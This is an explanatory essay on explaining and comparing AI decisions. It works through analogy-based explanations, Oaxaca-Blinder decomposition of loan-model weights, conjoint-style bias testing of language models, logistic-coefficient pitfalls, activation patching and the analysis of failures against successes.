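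In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues found that explanations based on examples led to better decisions than explanations based on features. Participants thought aloud while working on two prediction tasks with an AI's help. Feature-based explanations did not improve their decisions and made them follow the AI more when it was wrong. Example-based explanations helped people and the AI together do better than either did alone.

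Chen and colleagues found that people who overrode the AI drew on intuitions about the right answer, about which features ought to matter, and about what the AI can't do. A loan officer might feel that an applicant is obviously a good risk, that a year in the job shouldn't count for so much, or that the model has no information about someone's earlier career. An example could plausibly help with the last kind of intuition, because she can compare two people's files and notice something the model doesn't take into account.

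The two studies may disagree because they showed people different things. Casolin and colleagues say that the examples in Chen's study came with labels, which they left out of their own study because labels would have given one group extra information. When a loan officer sees that the model refused a similar man, it matters a great deal whether she also learns that he repaid his loan. Thinking aloud may also have made people study the examples more carefully. Chen's participants often said that feature explanations were easier to use, although they decided more accurately with examples.

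Earlier results are also inconsistent. Casolin and colleagues describe one study in which examples only helped people spot wrong advice. In another, feature explanations helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but examples did not. A third, in a clinical setting, found no significant difference in how often people accepted the AI's recommendations.

### Comparing a medical sign to a beak

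An example from the system's own records is not much use to someone who can't interpret it. A patient told that an AI based its diagnosis on "cribriform and fused glands" may not know what that means. *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2022) proposes explaining such concepts through common knowledge. In its example, these glands are a sign of prostate cancer in the way that a horn on the head is a sign of a unicorn. The patient still doesn't know what the glands are, but learns how strongly they count towards the diagnosis.

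To find out whether people without special training could write such analogies, the researchers recruited 100 online workers. Half explained why an AI might classify food as high or low in calories, and half explained how it might recognise a type of room. The workers chose from six sentence templates, which covered evidence for a conclusion, evidence against it and inconclusive evidence, and filled in the blanks with everyday things from another subject. For instance, chocolate and ice cream are a definite sign of high-calorie food, just as a keyboard is a definite sign of a computer.

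This produced 600 analogies. Five experts with at least a basic knowledge of machine learning rated 294 of them. An expert considered the everyday half of the analogy true as written in only 198 of 358 usable ratings. In another 49, it would have been true with the two things swapped, as in the researchers' example of a pink feather being a definite sign of a flamingo.

The experts rated the true analogies 4.1 out of 5 for simplicity and 4.2 for familiarity, but only 3.0 for how well the relation matched and 3.2 for helpfulness. Analogies with a better-matched relation tended to be rated more helpful (a correlation of 0.37), though simplicity correlated more strongly with helpfulness (0.47). The same person gave both ratings each time, so these correlations may partly reflect how much that person liked the analogy overall.

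The experts also disagreed widely. Their agreement about helpfulness was 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One analogy compared lemon being seldom found in high-calorie food to hair being irrelevant for recognising a human. Two experts gave it 5 for helpfulness, two gave it 1 and one gave it 2. The low scores seem right, because an ingredient seldom found in high-calorie food is evidence against high calories, whereas an irrelevant feature isn't evidence either way.

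### Do such analogies help people decide?

The same group then tested analogies in a harder task, described in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024). They showed 280 people without medical training 14 images of skin lesions and asked whether each was malignant or benign. As in the bird study, people answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right about ten of the 14.

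The AI is similar to our loan model. It estimates how strongly each of eight medical concepts, such as certain streaks or dots, is present in the image, multiplies each estimate by a weight, and adds up the results. The researchers described the weighted estimates in words, calling a large one a "definite" sign of the diagnosis and a smaller one "typically associated" with it.

One group saw no explanation. A second saw only the concept and the words "strong evidence" or "moderate evidence". A third read a plain sentence on which diagnosis the concept supported and how strongly. A fourth read the same sentence followed by an analogy, and a fifth could click a button to see the analogy.

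| Explanation | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 53% | 32% |
| Concept and strength | 64% | 49% | 48% |
| Plain sentence | 65% | 70% | 35% |
| Plain sentence and analogy | 62% | 54% | 39% |
| Plain sentence, analogy on request | 63% | 58% | 43% |

People who read the plain sentence accepted good corrections significantly more often than people who also got the analogy automatically. They also accepted them more often than people who got no explanation or only the concept and its strength. (One of the paper's summary tables lists the concept-and-strength group as having the better result, but the detailed figures show that the plain-sentence group did better.) The groups did not differ significantly in final accuracy or in how often people kept right answers.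 He and colleagues caution that the plain sentence may also encourage people to follow the AI when it is wrong.

Analogies did not help people learn either. Afterwards, participants had to identify which concepts point to a malignant lesion and which to a benign one. The four groups with explanations averaged between 0.52 and 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no significant difference between them.

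The likely reason is that the analogies added no information. The plain sentence already described a concept as a definite sign, and the program then picked an everyday example of a definite sign at random from a list the researchers had checked. One participant complained that this was "essentially saying water is wet". Only about a quarter of the people who always saw analogies found them helpful, compared with about half of those who could ask for one.

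Some of the analogies could also mislead. Participants read that a certain kind of streak is a definite sign of malignancy, so the absence of such streaks helps the AI to predict that a lesion is benign. The analogy was that a beak is a definite sign of a bird. But every bird has a beak, so an animal without one can't be a bird, whereas a malignant lesion may well have no such streaks. Anyone who took the analogy seriously would therefore be too confident that a lesion without them was benign.

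### As accurate as the weather forecast

An analogy can also describe the whole system. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) examines why people often follow an AI less than its accuracy would justify. Perhaps they don't understand what "75% accurate" means. In the main study, 281 people decided whether to approve ten loan applications, each described by 12 facts. They made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also saw that the AI was 75% accurate. The third group saw this figure with a comparison to either the five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

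People who saw an analogy made the right final decision in 48% of cases, compared with 55% for people who saw only the accuracy figure and 54% for people who saw neither. The difference was significant. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they followed the AI, so the study doesn't show exactly how the analogies worsened decisions. The researchers suspect that the analogies drew attention to the risk of relying on the AI, while people overestimated their own skill. However, the study didn't measure how people rated their own skill.

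People seemed to like familiar analogies. They rated the weather forecast analogy 3.7 out of 5 for usefulness, the vaccine analogy 3.3 and the train analogy 2.4. Those who knew the subject of their analogy well also rated the AI as more understandable. Ten of the 32 people with a favourable opinion said the analogy made the accuracy easier to understand, while 14 of the 57 with an unfavourable opinion said the percentage was already clear enough. But nobody tested what participants had understood, so there is no way to check these impressions.

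An analogy also carries over people's beliefs about the familiar subject. One participant didn't trust weather forecasts and "thought the same of the system", so the comparison conveyed to him a figure well below 75%. The vaccine comparison has a different problem. A vaccine efficacy of 75% means that vaccinated people fall ill at a quarter of the rate of unvaccinated people, many of whom would have stayed well anyway, so it isn't the share of people for whom the vaccine "works". Someone who knew this could reasonably have found the comparison confusing.

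In a follow-up study, 248 people each made 12 decisions, four with each of three analogies. They knew far less about French trains than about forecasts or the vaccine, but they followed the AI about equally often with all three analogies. This suggests that a more familiar analogy would not have helped in the main study. The follow-up doesn't show whether any analogy was better than none, because everyone saw one with every decision.

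Better understanding might not have changed much. The AI was right about seven of the ten applications in the main study, while participants averaged 52%, so they would have done better by following it every time. To do better than the AI, they would have had to know which recommendations were wrong, and an overall accuracy figure can't show that because it is the same for every applicant. Our applicant would learn even less from it, since it doesn't explain why the model refused her.

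### Checking an analogy before using it

If people understand analogies by matching relations, as Gentner proposed, then anyone writing one should first ask which relations really correspond. Drawing on research on analogy, He and colleagues set out similar conditions. Each element should have a single counterpart, the two sides should share relations, and these relations should be connected so that people can draw inferences from them. But people may also draw inferences that hold only for the familiar side, so the writer also needs to ask where the two sides differ and what someone who missed the difference would wrongly predict.

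| Analogy | What corresponds | Where it breaks | False prediction it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man approved after eight years in his job | The same model scored both people, and years in the job count in the same way | Other applicants may earn much less than he does | Eight years is enough for any loan of 30,000 (at an income of 30,000, the model refuses, with −0.3) |
| Streaks are a sign of cancer as a beak is of a bird | The feature points to the category | Every bird has a beak, but some cancers have no streaks | A lesion without streaks is harmless |
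| Fireplaces are seldom in bedrooms, as dogs are seldom in fish tanks | One thing is seldom found in the other | Some bedrooms do have fireplaces | A room with a fireplace can't be a bedroom |
| The AI is as accurate as the five-day forecast | Both are right about 75% of the time | People have their own opinions of forecasts | The AI is wrong as often as forecasts seem to be |

The fireplace analogy comes from the 2022 study, which used it as an example of the highest rating for helpfulness. An expert can evidently find an analogy helpful without noticing that it greatly exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

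A prediction test would be a better check than a rating, provided it includes cases where the analogy fails. To test the beak analogy, researchers could show people a lesion with no streaks but several other signs of cancer, and ask what the AI will conclude. If people who had read the analogy said "benign" more often than people who had read only the plain sentence, the analogy would have made the AI harder to predict, even if they found it helpful.

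## How can factor weights and decision rules be compared across conditions?

So far the bank has scored everyone with the same weights. Suppose it adds a second set for self-employed applicants. For them, each thousand of income counts for 0.02 instead of 0.05, perhaps because their incomes vary more from year to year. Each year in the business counts for 0.5 instead of 0.2. The constant and the weight on the loan stay the same. Salaried work and self-employment are then two conditions, and the bank can compare the weights between them.

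### One application, two sets of weights

The simplest comparison runs one application, such as our applicant's, through both sets.

| | Salaried | Self-employed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Income of 40,000 | +2.0 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Two years | +0.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Loan of 30,000 | −2.4 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Score | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

If she were self-employed, her score would be 0.6 points lower, because the smaller weight on income would subtract 1.2 points and the larger weight on years would add 0.6.

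The bank would also have to give her different advice if she were self-employed. With the same figures, she would need to request a loan of only 10,000, earn 120,000, or have been in business for 5.2 years to be approved. The first of the bank's two scales treats 10,000 of income, two years and 10,000 of loan as equal changes. On that scale, the smallest change that would get her approved as a salaried applicant is a smaller loan, while as a self-employed applicant it is about three more years in business.

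Subtracting one set of weights from the other also shows who gains. Compared with the other set, the self-employed weights add 0.3 for every year in the business and take away 0.03 for every thousand of income, so people score higher under them if they have more than one year in the business for each 10,000 they earn. At an income of 40,000, the break-even point is four years. People could use this rule to predict how the two groups will fare, but it is hard to see from the two lists of weights.

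### Different applicants or different weights?

The bank may also want to compare whole groups. Suppose the average salaried applicant matches ours and so scores −1.0. The average self-employed applicant earns 35,000, has been in business for four years and also wants 30,000, and so scores −0.7. The self-employed average is 0.3 higher, either because the applicants' facts differ or because the model weights those facts differently.

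To separate the two, the bank can score the average self-employed applicant with the salaried weights. The result is −0.85. Half of the gap, from −1.0 to −0.85, therefore comes from the applicants, who earn less but have more years behind them. The other half, from −0.85 to −0.7, comes from the weights. In general:

gap = sum of [salaried weight × difference in averages] + sum of [difference in weights × self-employed average]

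Economists call this the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) compares it with a method that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. Her method measured how much of the difference between two groups' death rates came from differences in their make-up, such as age. In 1973, Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca split differences in average wages in the same way, using regression, which finds the weights that best fit a set of data. The two methods give identical results only when the outcome is yes or no, every factor is a category, and the regression is linear. Kitagawa's method needs only the rates for each group, so a bank could use it without sharing individual records.

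However, the even split between applicants and weights depends on which weights the bank used for the comparison. It scored the self-employed with salaried weights, but it could equally have scored the salaried with self-employed weights or used the average of both sets.

| Weights used to value the difference between applicants | Gap due to the applicants | Gap due to the weights |
|---|---|---|
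| Salaried | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Self-employed | +0.90 | −0.60 |
| Average of both | +0.525 | −0.225 |

Even the sign of the effect depends on which group the weights are applied to. The self-employed, with four years in business, gain 0.15 from having their own weights, while the average salaried applicant, with only two years, would lose 0.6 under those weights. The first row is relevant to a self-employed person who asks whether the separate weights hurt people like her, and the second to a salaried applicant thinking of starting a business.

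Oaxaca and Sierminska mention another variant that adds a third part for the interaction between applicants and weights. Here the applicants would account for 0.15, the weights for −0.6 and the interaction for 0.75. The interaction is so large because the self-employed have more of exactly what counts in their favor under their own weights. This variant avoids assigning the 0.75 to either the applicants or the weights, but an explanation based on an interaction probably wouldn't satisfy many applicants.

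Wage studies often use the part due to weights as an estimate of discrimination, as Oaxaca did in his original work on women's pay. This is risky when the data omit a relevant factor, such as school quality, because that factor's effect can end up in the weights. Our bank avoids this problem because it knows its own formula, but someone outside the bank would have to estimate it.

### Estimating the weights of an opaque system

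If the model is a weighted sum and reveals its scores, an outsider can work out each group's constant and three weights from just four well-chosen applications in that group. Real systems rarely meet these conditions, so the usual approach is to invent many applications in which the factors vary independently, record the system's outputs, and fit a regression to the results. Because income is then unrelated to years or loan size, any systematic difference between the scores of high and low earners must come from income.

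To compare conditions, the regression includes a term for each factor multiplied by the condition. If S is 1 for the self-employed and 0 for everyone else, the bank's two formulas become one:

score = −1 + 0.05 × income + 0.2 × years − 0.08 × loan + S × (−0.03 × income + 0.3 × years)

The numbers in the last bracket are the differences between the two sets of weights. An outsider who estimates these differences directly can also test whether each could be zero.

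Psychologists developed this approach to study how people make judgments. In policy capturing, they collect many of a person's decisions and use regression to estimate how much weight each piece of information carried. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) describes a 2003 study that compared guidelines for treating depression with what individual practitioners prescribed, and found that the practitioners' weights differed from those in the guidelines. Political scientists use a similar method, conjoint analysis, to study voters. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2020) explains that most such studies randomise all the features of an imaginary candidate or policy, then estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support compared with a baseline, averaged over the other features.

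People tire after a few dozen imaginary candidates. Language models don't, so researchers can test them on every possible combination.

### What a language model looks for in a freelancer

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The researchers work at Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers that used the model. They invented 10,800 profiles of software developers by combining every value of skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, education, working arrangements and past employers with first names that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and asked the model to rate the probability of hiring on a ten-point scale. The model scored each of the 172,800 pairs three times.

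A simple weighted sum accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. A more flexible method that allows factors to interact reached 93%, so Gemini behaved much like our loan model. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, no track record on the platform by 1.2, and quite different skills by 0.7. Candidates lost points for charging either more or less than the client's rate, and Gemini's output sometimes described a lower rate as a sign of inexperience. The names had almost no average effect (0.002 points or less).

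The weights did differ between groups, however. A perfectly matched candidate with an Arabic name scored 0.026 lower than an identical one with a European man's name. But the model penalised the candidate with the Arabic name 0.071 less for inexperience, so he scored 0.045 higher when both were inexperienced. It penalised him 0.068 more for having no track record, so he scored 0.094 lower when both lacked one. These differences partly cancel out in an average over all profiles. They are also tiny on a ten-point scale, and with so many pairs even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model is harsher on minority candidates with weak signals, which fits the result for track record but not for experience.

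For remote work, the model also put more weight on skills, experience and reputation. It penalized inexperience more heavily for large companies' projects than for small companies' projects. The recruiter's gender made no significant difference.

In a follow-up, the researchers had the model rank three profiles at a time. Skills became by far the most important factor, and names and education gained weight compared with the scoring task. This comparison uses each factor's share of the total weight, so a large rise for skills pushes the other shares down even if those factors influence the model as much as before. The ranking prompt printed in the paper is identical to the scoring prompt, presumably by mistake, so it's unclear exactly what the model had to do. The lack of an average gender effect among developers didn't carry over to another occupation, even with the same model. When the researchers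 repeated the scoring with writers of web content, women's names significantly lowered the average score.

### Comparing two whole sets of weights

When there are many factors, it can help to express the similarity of two sets of weights as one number. Weller and Barkett use cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. They first put all the factors on a common scale, which affects the result. If we count the loan model's income and loan in thousands, its salaried and self-employed weights have a similarity of 0.96. If we measure each factor in units of its typical spread (10,000, two years and 10,000), the similarity is 0.86.

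They compared five language models with the decision policy they derived from a well-known set of German credit records. On a balanced sample of 600 cases, the similarities ranged from −0.25 to 0.06, so none of the models weighted the facts much like that policy. The models were still consistent, and the facts of a case predicted their decisions well. But those decisions matched the records only 44% to 54% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

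The researchers then added a description of the bank's weights to the prompt and compared the models' weights under the two prompts. The share of weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35 on average, and the share on the length of the loan rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The bank's policy also relied on sex and marital status and on being a foreign worker, but the share on sex and marital status hardly changed (0.08 to 0.07), and the share on being a foreign worker fell in four of the five models. Overall similarity still never exceeded 0.21.

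Weller and Barkett think the models may have resisted a discriminatory policy, though they also consider that the models may be unable to adopt any arbitrary policy or may be bad at the task. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but they show a change that wouldn't be visible from accuracy alone.

Cosine similarity also compares only the weights, not the constant, so two banks can have a similarity of 1 even if one approves nearly everyone and the other nearly no one. Before the researchers described the bank's weights, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, though both had similarities to the bank's policy close to zero.

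### Differences that are not really there

Two sets of estimated weights will almost never be identical, and several things other than the system can make them differ.

Correlation between factors, which is common in real cases, can make estimated weights misleading to compare. Suppose the model's true weights are 0.05 per 1,000 of income and 0.2 per year in the job, and that among the bank's past applicants every extra year came with exactly 4,000 more income. Each extra year would then raise the score by 0.4, half of it through income. A regression could not discover this split, because weights of 0.1 for income and 0 for years, or 0 and 0.4, would fit equally well. If the bank estimated the weights separately for two branches, it might get 0.1 and 0 for one and 0 and 0.4 for the other, although the model treated both the same.

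Correlations in real data are weaker than this, but they make estimates unstable in the same way. Weller and Barkett used real credit cases, in which larger loans generally run for longer, so their separate figures for loan size and loan length may be somewhat unstable. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided the problem by varying every factor independently. As a result, their profiles don't resemble the real market, where a developer with one year of experience is probably less likely than an experienced one to charge €500 a day.

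The choice of baseline can also create false differences. SHAP and related methods, which build on the Shapley value from game theory, measure each factor's contribution against an average case. For a weighted sum with independent factors, the contribution is the weight times the distance from the average. Our applicant earns 40,000, the same as the average salaried applicant, so her income contributes 0. If she were self-employed and the bank compared her with the average self-employed applicant, who earns 35,000, her income would contribute 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. Income would seem to matter more for the self-employed, although its weight for them is less than half as large. To compare weights this way, the bank has to use the same baseline for both groups.

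The choice of baseline can also distort comparisons between categories in conjoint studies. Suppose a model gives men 8 points if they charge the client's rate and 7 if they charge less, and gives women 7.5 and 7 respectively. The model treats men and women who charge less the same, but gives women half a point less than men for charging the client's rate. If the client's rate is the baseline, however, charging less lowers women's scores by half a point and men's by a whole point, which makes the model seem more lenient towards women. Reporting the average score for each combination of gender and rate avoids this confusion.

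When a system gives only yes-or-no decisions, researchers usually fit a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes. All of its weights shrink as the decisions depend more on factors outside the regression. Suppose two branches of a bank give income the same importance, but an unrecorded factor, such as the manager's impression of the applicant, has twice as much influence in one of them. The estimated weight for income will be smaller in that branch, even if the manager's impressions are unrelated to income. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, warns that for this reason we can't simply compare such weights across groups, samples or points in time.

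Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, illustrates the problem with promotions of biochemists to associate professor. The weight for time served was 1.91 for men and 1.41 for women, as Williams (2019) reports in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*. The constant shrank by nearly the same proportion as the weight (ratios of 0.76 and 0.74), which we would expect if women's promotions depended more on factors missing from the data, even if their years of service counted just as much. Allison points out that a combined regression with factor-by-group terms has the same weakness, and he proposes tests that adjust for it. Where a system's scores are available, as Gemini's were, an ordinary linear regression avoids the difficulty. Cosine similarity is also less affected, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change their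 proportions.

In the biochemists' data, the test for a difference between the two weights gave a value of 2.24, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The gap between 1.91 and 1.41 could well be sampling error, although each weight on its own is clearly different from zero.

People often make the opposite mistake and conclude that two weights differ because only one is significant. Suppose an outsider estimates the bank's income weight at 0.05 for salaried applicants, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 0.01, and at 0.02 for the self-employed, with a standard error of 0.015. Only the first is significant. But the difference of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.018, the square root of 0.01² + 0.015², so it is only about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. In this case the difference is real, but the outsider needs more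 applications to establish it.

### Finding the cases on which two sets of rules disagree

Some systems decide by rules, arranged as a list checked from the top or as a tree of questions. These rules have no weights to subtract, and comparing their wording can mislead, so it is better to look for cases that two sets of rules decide differently.

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a short list of rules. It refuses anyone with less than one year in their job, then anyone who wants more than 25,000 on an income below 50,000, and approves everyone else. A year later it publishes a new list, which starts with the rule about loans above 25,000, then refuses anyone with less than *two* years in their job, and approves everyone else.

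To compare the lists, we pair each of the three ways the old list can reach a decision with each of the three ways the new one can, which gives nine combinations. We discard those whose conditions no applicant could meet and those where both lists give the same answer. The remaining combinations cover people who have been in their job for at least one year but less than two, and who either want no more than 25,000 or earn at least 50,000. The old list approved these people, but the new one refuses them. If 60 of the last 1,000 applicants fit this description, the change affects 6% of them.

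Swapping the order of the rules made no difference, because both lead to a refusal. Order matters when rules lead to different decisions. For example, if the bank also had a rule approving anyone who earns over 80,000, someone earning 90,000 with six months in the job would get a loan only if that rule came before the one about time in the job.

Two large trees can have hundreds of endings each, which makes tens of thousands of possible pairs. A program can search every pair, or it can run both trees on many applications and collect the disagreements. Running the trees is quicker but may miss rare combinations. The share of disagreements also depends on who applies, so trees that disagree on 6% of applications at one branch office could disagree on 20% at another where many customers have just changed jobs.

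The same method can compare a neural network's behaviour in two conditions if a program first fits a tree to the network's decisions in each. But fitted trees are unstable, and changing a few cases in the data can change even the first question in the tree. A sensible precaution is to fit two trees to random halves of the data from a single condition. If those disagree on 5% of cases and the trees from different conditions disagree on 6%, there is little reason to think that the network behaves differently in the two conditions. The cases on which the trees disagree should then be run through the network itself, since either tree may be a poor copy of it.

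### Knowing a fact and using it

Comparing inputs and outputs can show that a factor had no effect, but not why. The system may not have detected the factor, or it may have detected it but not used it in the decision.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) separate these possibilities for 13 language models in *What Counts as Evidence?*. In their scenarios, two sources contradict each other, and one has been right more often. The researchers made minimal pairs by swapping the sources' track records and changing nothing else, then measured how many percentage points the swap moved each model's choices. In separate requests, they asked the models which source had the better record. They also varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence or repeated the same evidence.

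| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping track records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |

All four models could tell which source was better. GPT-6 Sol always followed it, whereas the swap made no difference to Qwen's choices. Someone could use the table to predict fairly well which source each model would follow in a similar dispute, but could not do so knowing only whether the models recognised the better source. These effects also depend on the prompt. Adding a principle for weighing evidence to a structured record of that evidence increased the effect of track records by 39.2 points in one Qwen model and 47.2 in another.

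*Represented but misread* (2026) looks for the same kind of gap inside the models. The researchers used probes, simple programs that read a piece of information from a network's internal numbers, on language models that had to judge whether reviews were deceptive. After the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, all the models took long, detailed reviews to be truthful, although length and detail were almost unrelated to the truth (a correlation of 0.03). They ignored first-person pronouns, the most informative single cue (−0.33). Yet the probes on the same models combined the cues almost exactly as the truth required, with a match of 0.97 to 0.99. The researchers acknowledge that this close match is partly built in. Even so, the models contained information that their answers used poorly.

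*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates factor weights directly from a model's internal numbers. The researchers measured how strongly the model's internal state represented jealousy and several of its possible component factors, then used regression to estimate each factor's weight at each layer. They also included a placebo factor, which should have a weight near zero. A placebo can expose some statistical artefacts, but the method still shows only which internal quantities are correlated. Researchers have to change a quantity to find out whether the model uses it.

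### Swapping part of the computation

Activation patching does this with a minimal pair. Imagine a language model that reads loan applications and answers "approve" or "refuse". It refuses our applicant's request for 30,000 but approves the identical form with 17,500. Researchers can look for the place where the difference arises in four steps:

1. They run the model on the approved form and save its activations at each layer for each piece of the text.
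2. They run it on the refused form.
3. During this second run, they replace the activations at one place, for example those for the loan amount in the tenth layer, with the saved ones, and let the model finish.
4. They check how far the answer has moved towards approval.

Researchers usually measure the last step by comparing the model's internal scores for the two answers. Suppose "approve" scores 3 points lower than "refuse" on the refused form and 2 points higher on the approved one. If "approve" leads by 1 point after the swap, the swap has moved the gap by 4 of the 5 points, or 80%. The researchers then repeat the procedure for other layers and other parts of the text. The two forms must be the same length so that each saved activation has a counterpart in the other run.

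Some of the results are trivial. Swapping the activations for the loan amount in the first layer is much the same as changing the amount on the form. Swapping the activations from which the model produces its answer in the last layer just transfers the finished answer. The interesting swaps are in the layers between, where the model might be comparing the loan with the applicant's income.

Researchers could also use the method to compare conditions by making one minimal pair for a salaried applicant and another for a self-employed one, then checking whether the same places in the model matter for both. If they don't, the model probably processes the two groups in partly different ways, even if its decisions look similar.

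Patching provides better evidence than a probe, because researchers change something and watch the result. But an 80% effect shows only that the activations in that place can carry the difference between these two forms. It doesn't show what the model computes there or what other information those activations may carry. A small effect doesn't prove that a place is irrelevant either, because the model may have the same information somewhere else. Copying in the other direction, from the refused run to the approved one, can give a different result, so both are worth trying. The swap may also create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally and makes the model behave unusually. Finally, the result may not apply to other pairs of forms, since a place that matters for the size of the loan may have nothing to do with years in the job.

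### Can people read two sets of weights?

Little is known about whether people draw the right conclusions from factor weights shown side by side. In Hase and Bansal's prediction tests, factor weights helped people somewhat to predict judgements about income, but people saw the weights for only one case at a time. According to *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, a table of weights does little by itself to help people understand an object-recognition system, but becomes useful together with examples of the system's successes and failures. This judgement is plausible but does not come from an experiment.

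Applicants typically differ by about two years in the job and by about 10,000 in income and loan size. Among salaried applicants, differences of that size change the score by 0.4 for years, 0.5 for income and 0.8 for the loan, so years matter least. A reader who looks only at the weights may conclude that years matter most, because their weight (0.2) is the largest. Among the self-employed, the same calculation gives 1.0 for years, 0.2 for income and 0.8 for the loan, so years do matter most.

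Mueller and colleagues suggest deciding first what users should learn, then choosing contrasts that would teach it. If the bank wants people to understand that self-employment makes experience count for more and income for less, they might learn this faster from two example applicants than from two lists of weights. The first applicant earns 60,000, has two years of experience and wants to borrow 30,000. The model approves her if she is salaried (score 0) and refuses her if she is self-employed (−1.2). The second earns 40,000, has six years of experience and wants to borrow the same amount. The model refuses him if he is salaried (−0.2) and approves him if he is self-employed (0.4).

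An experiment could show one group the weights and another group these two applicants, then ask both groups to predict the model's decisions on new applications from salaried and self-employed people. Some of the new applicants should be near the break-even point of one year for every 10,000 of income, where a rough idea that "experience counts for more" is not enough to predict the decision.

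## What does setting failures beside successes reveal?

The comparisons so far mostly help people predict what a system will decide. People who work with the system also need to know when it will be wrong. To find out, someone has to collect its mistakes, look for what they have in common, and compare them with its successes, because a feature that appears in most of the mistakes may be just as common when the system is right.

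### Sixty failures in the snow

Suppose a road authority uses a program to sort roadside camera photos by vehicle type. An analyst checks 1,000 photos and finds that the program misclassified 100. Trees are visible in 75 of the failures and 675 of the 900 successes. The error rate is therefore 10% with or without trees, so trees make no difference. If the analyst had looked only at the failures, trees would have seemed a bigger problem than snow, which is visible in 60 of them.

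Snow is visible in only 90 of the successes, so the program got 60 of 150 snowy photos wrong (40%), compared with 40 of 850 (4.7%) without snow. Sorting the photos by light as well weakens this seemingly strong evidence that snow causes the errors.

| | With snow | Without snow |
|---|---|---|
| Dusk | 58 of 120 wrong (48%) | 5 of 10 wrong (50%) |
| Day | 2 of 30 wrong (7%) | 35 of 840 wrong (4%) |
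| All photos | 60 of 150 wrong (40%) | 40 of 850 wrong (4.7%) |

The program is wrong about half the time at dusk, with or without snow, and is seldom wrong by day. Snow seemed to matter because 80% of the snowy photos were taken at dusk, compared with about 1% of the others. Dusk is a confounder, a factor related to both the suspected cause and the outcome. If dusk photos made up 13% of each group, as they do of the whole set, the error rates would be 12.1% with snow and 10.1% without, a gap of 2 percentage points instead of 35.

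Anyone looking only at the failures would also have missed the dusk photos without snow. These account for only five of the 100 failures, but the program gets half of all such photos wrong. Because there are only ten of them, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If it were 20%, snow would more than double the risk at dusk. The analyst needs more dusk photos without snow before she can say that snow is harmless.

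### From a pattern to a cause

The analyst first had to decide what counts as a failure. This is fairly easy for photos but often hard for loans. A refusal is a mistake if the applicant would have repaid, and the bank usually doesn't find out because it didn't lend the money. The two refused applicants who scored −1.04 are an exception, because they borrowed elsewhere and the bank learned whether they repaid.

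She then matched the photos by time of day and compared error rates within the dusk group and within the day group. She could also match them by camera, season or type of vehicle. If she tries many features, some will seem to matter by chance, so she should check any pattern on a separate set of photos.

Matching works only for factors she has thought of, so the last step is to change the suspected factor and test the program again. She could take 100 snow-free daytime photos that the program classified correctly, make one darker copy of each and another with added snow, and run both sets. If the program misclassifies 45 of the dark copies and four of the snowy ones, darkness is the better explanation. But the editing itself can cause errors, so she also needs copies with an equally large change that shouldn't matter, such as a different sky. Darkening a photo also wouldn't reproduce the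 headlights and long shadows of real dusk.

No such test could explain why refusing one of the two loan applicants was a mistake and refusing the other wasn't, because their forms were identical. The cause has to be something the form leaves out, such as the fifteen years one of them had spent in the same trade.

### Finding such contrasts among thousands of errors

One way to find patterns in failures is to ask the people who run into them. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) had online workers write a sentence about why they thought a neural network had failed. The network detected whether people in photos were wearing glasses. It was right on more than 99% of its test images, so its failures were hard to find. A tool called Deblinder groups the reports by the words they use, and a developer who notices many mentions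 of sunglasses, for example, can hypothesize that sunglasses cause errors. Ten AI practitioners tried the tool and found consistent types of failure. Training the network on more images of those types improved it.

These reports cover only failures. If 60 of 100 mention snow, the developer knows how common snow is among the reported errors, but not how often the system fails in snow. Deblinder therefore lets developers search for similar images and alter existing ones, which can supply the missing successes. The approach also depends on users noticing when the output is wrong. Our refused applicant couldn't report her refusal as a mistake unless she proved that she would have repaid.

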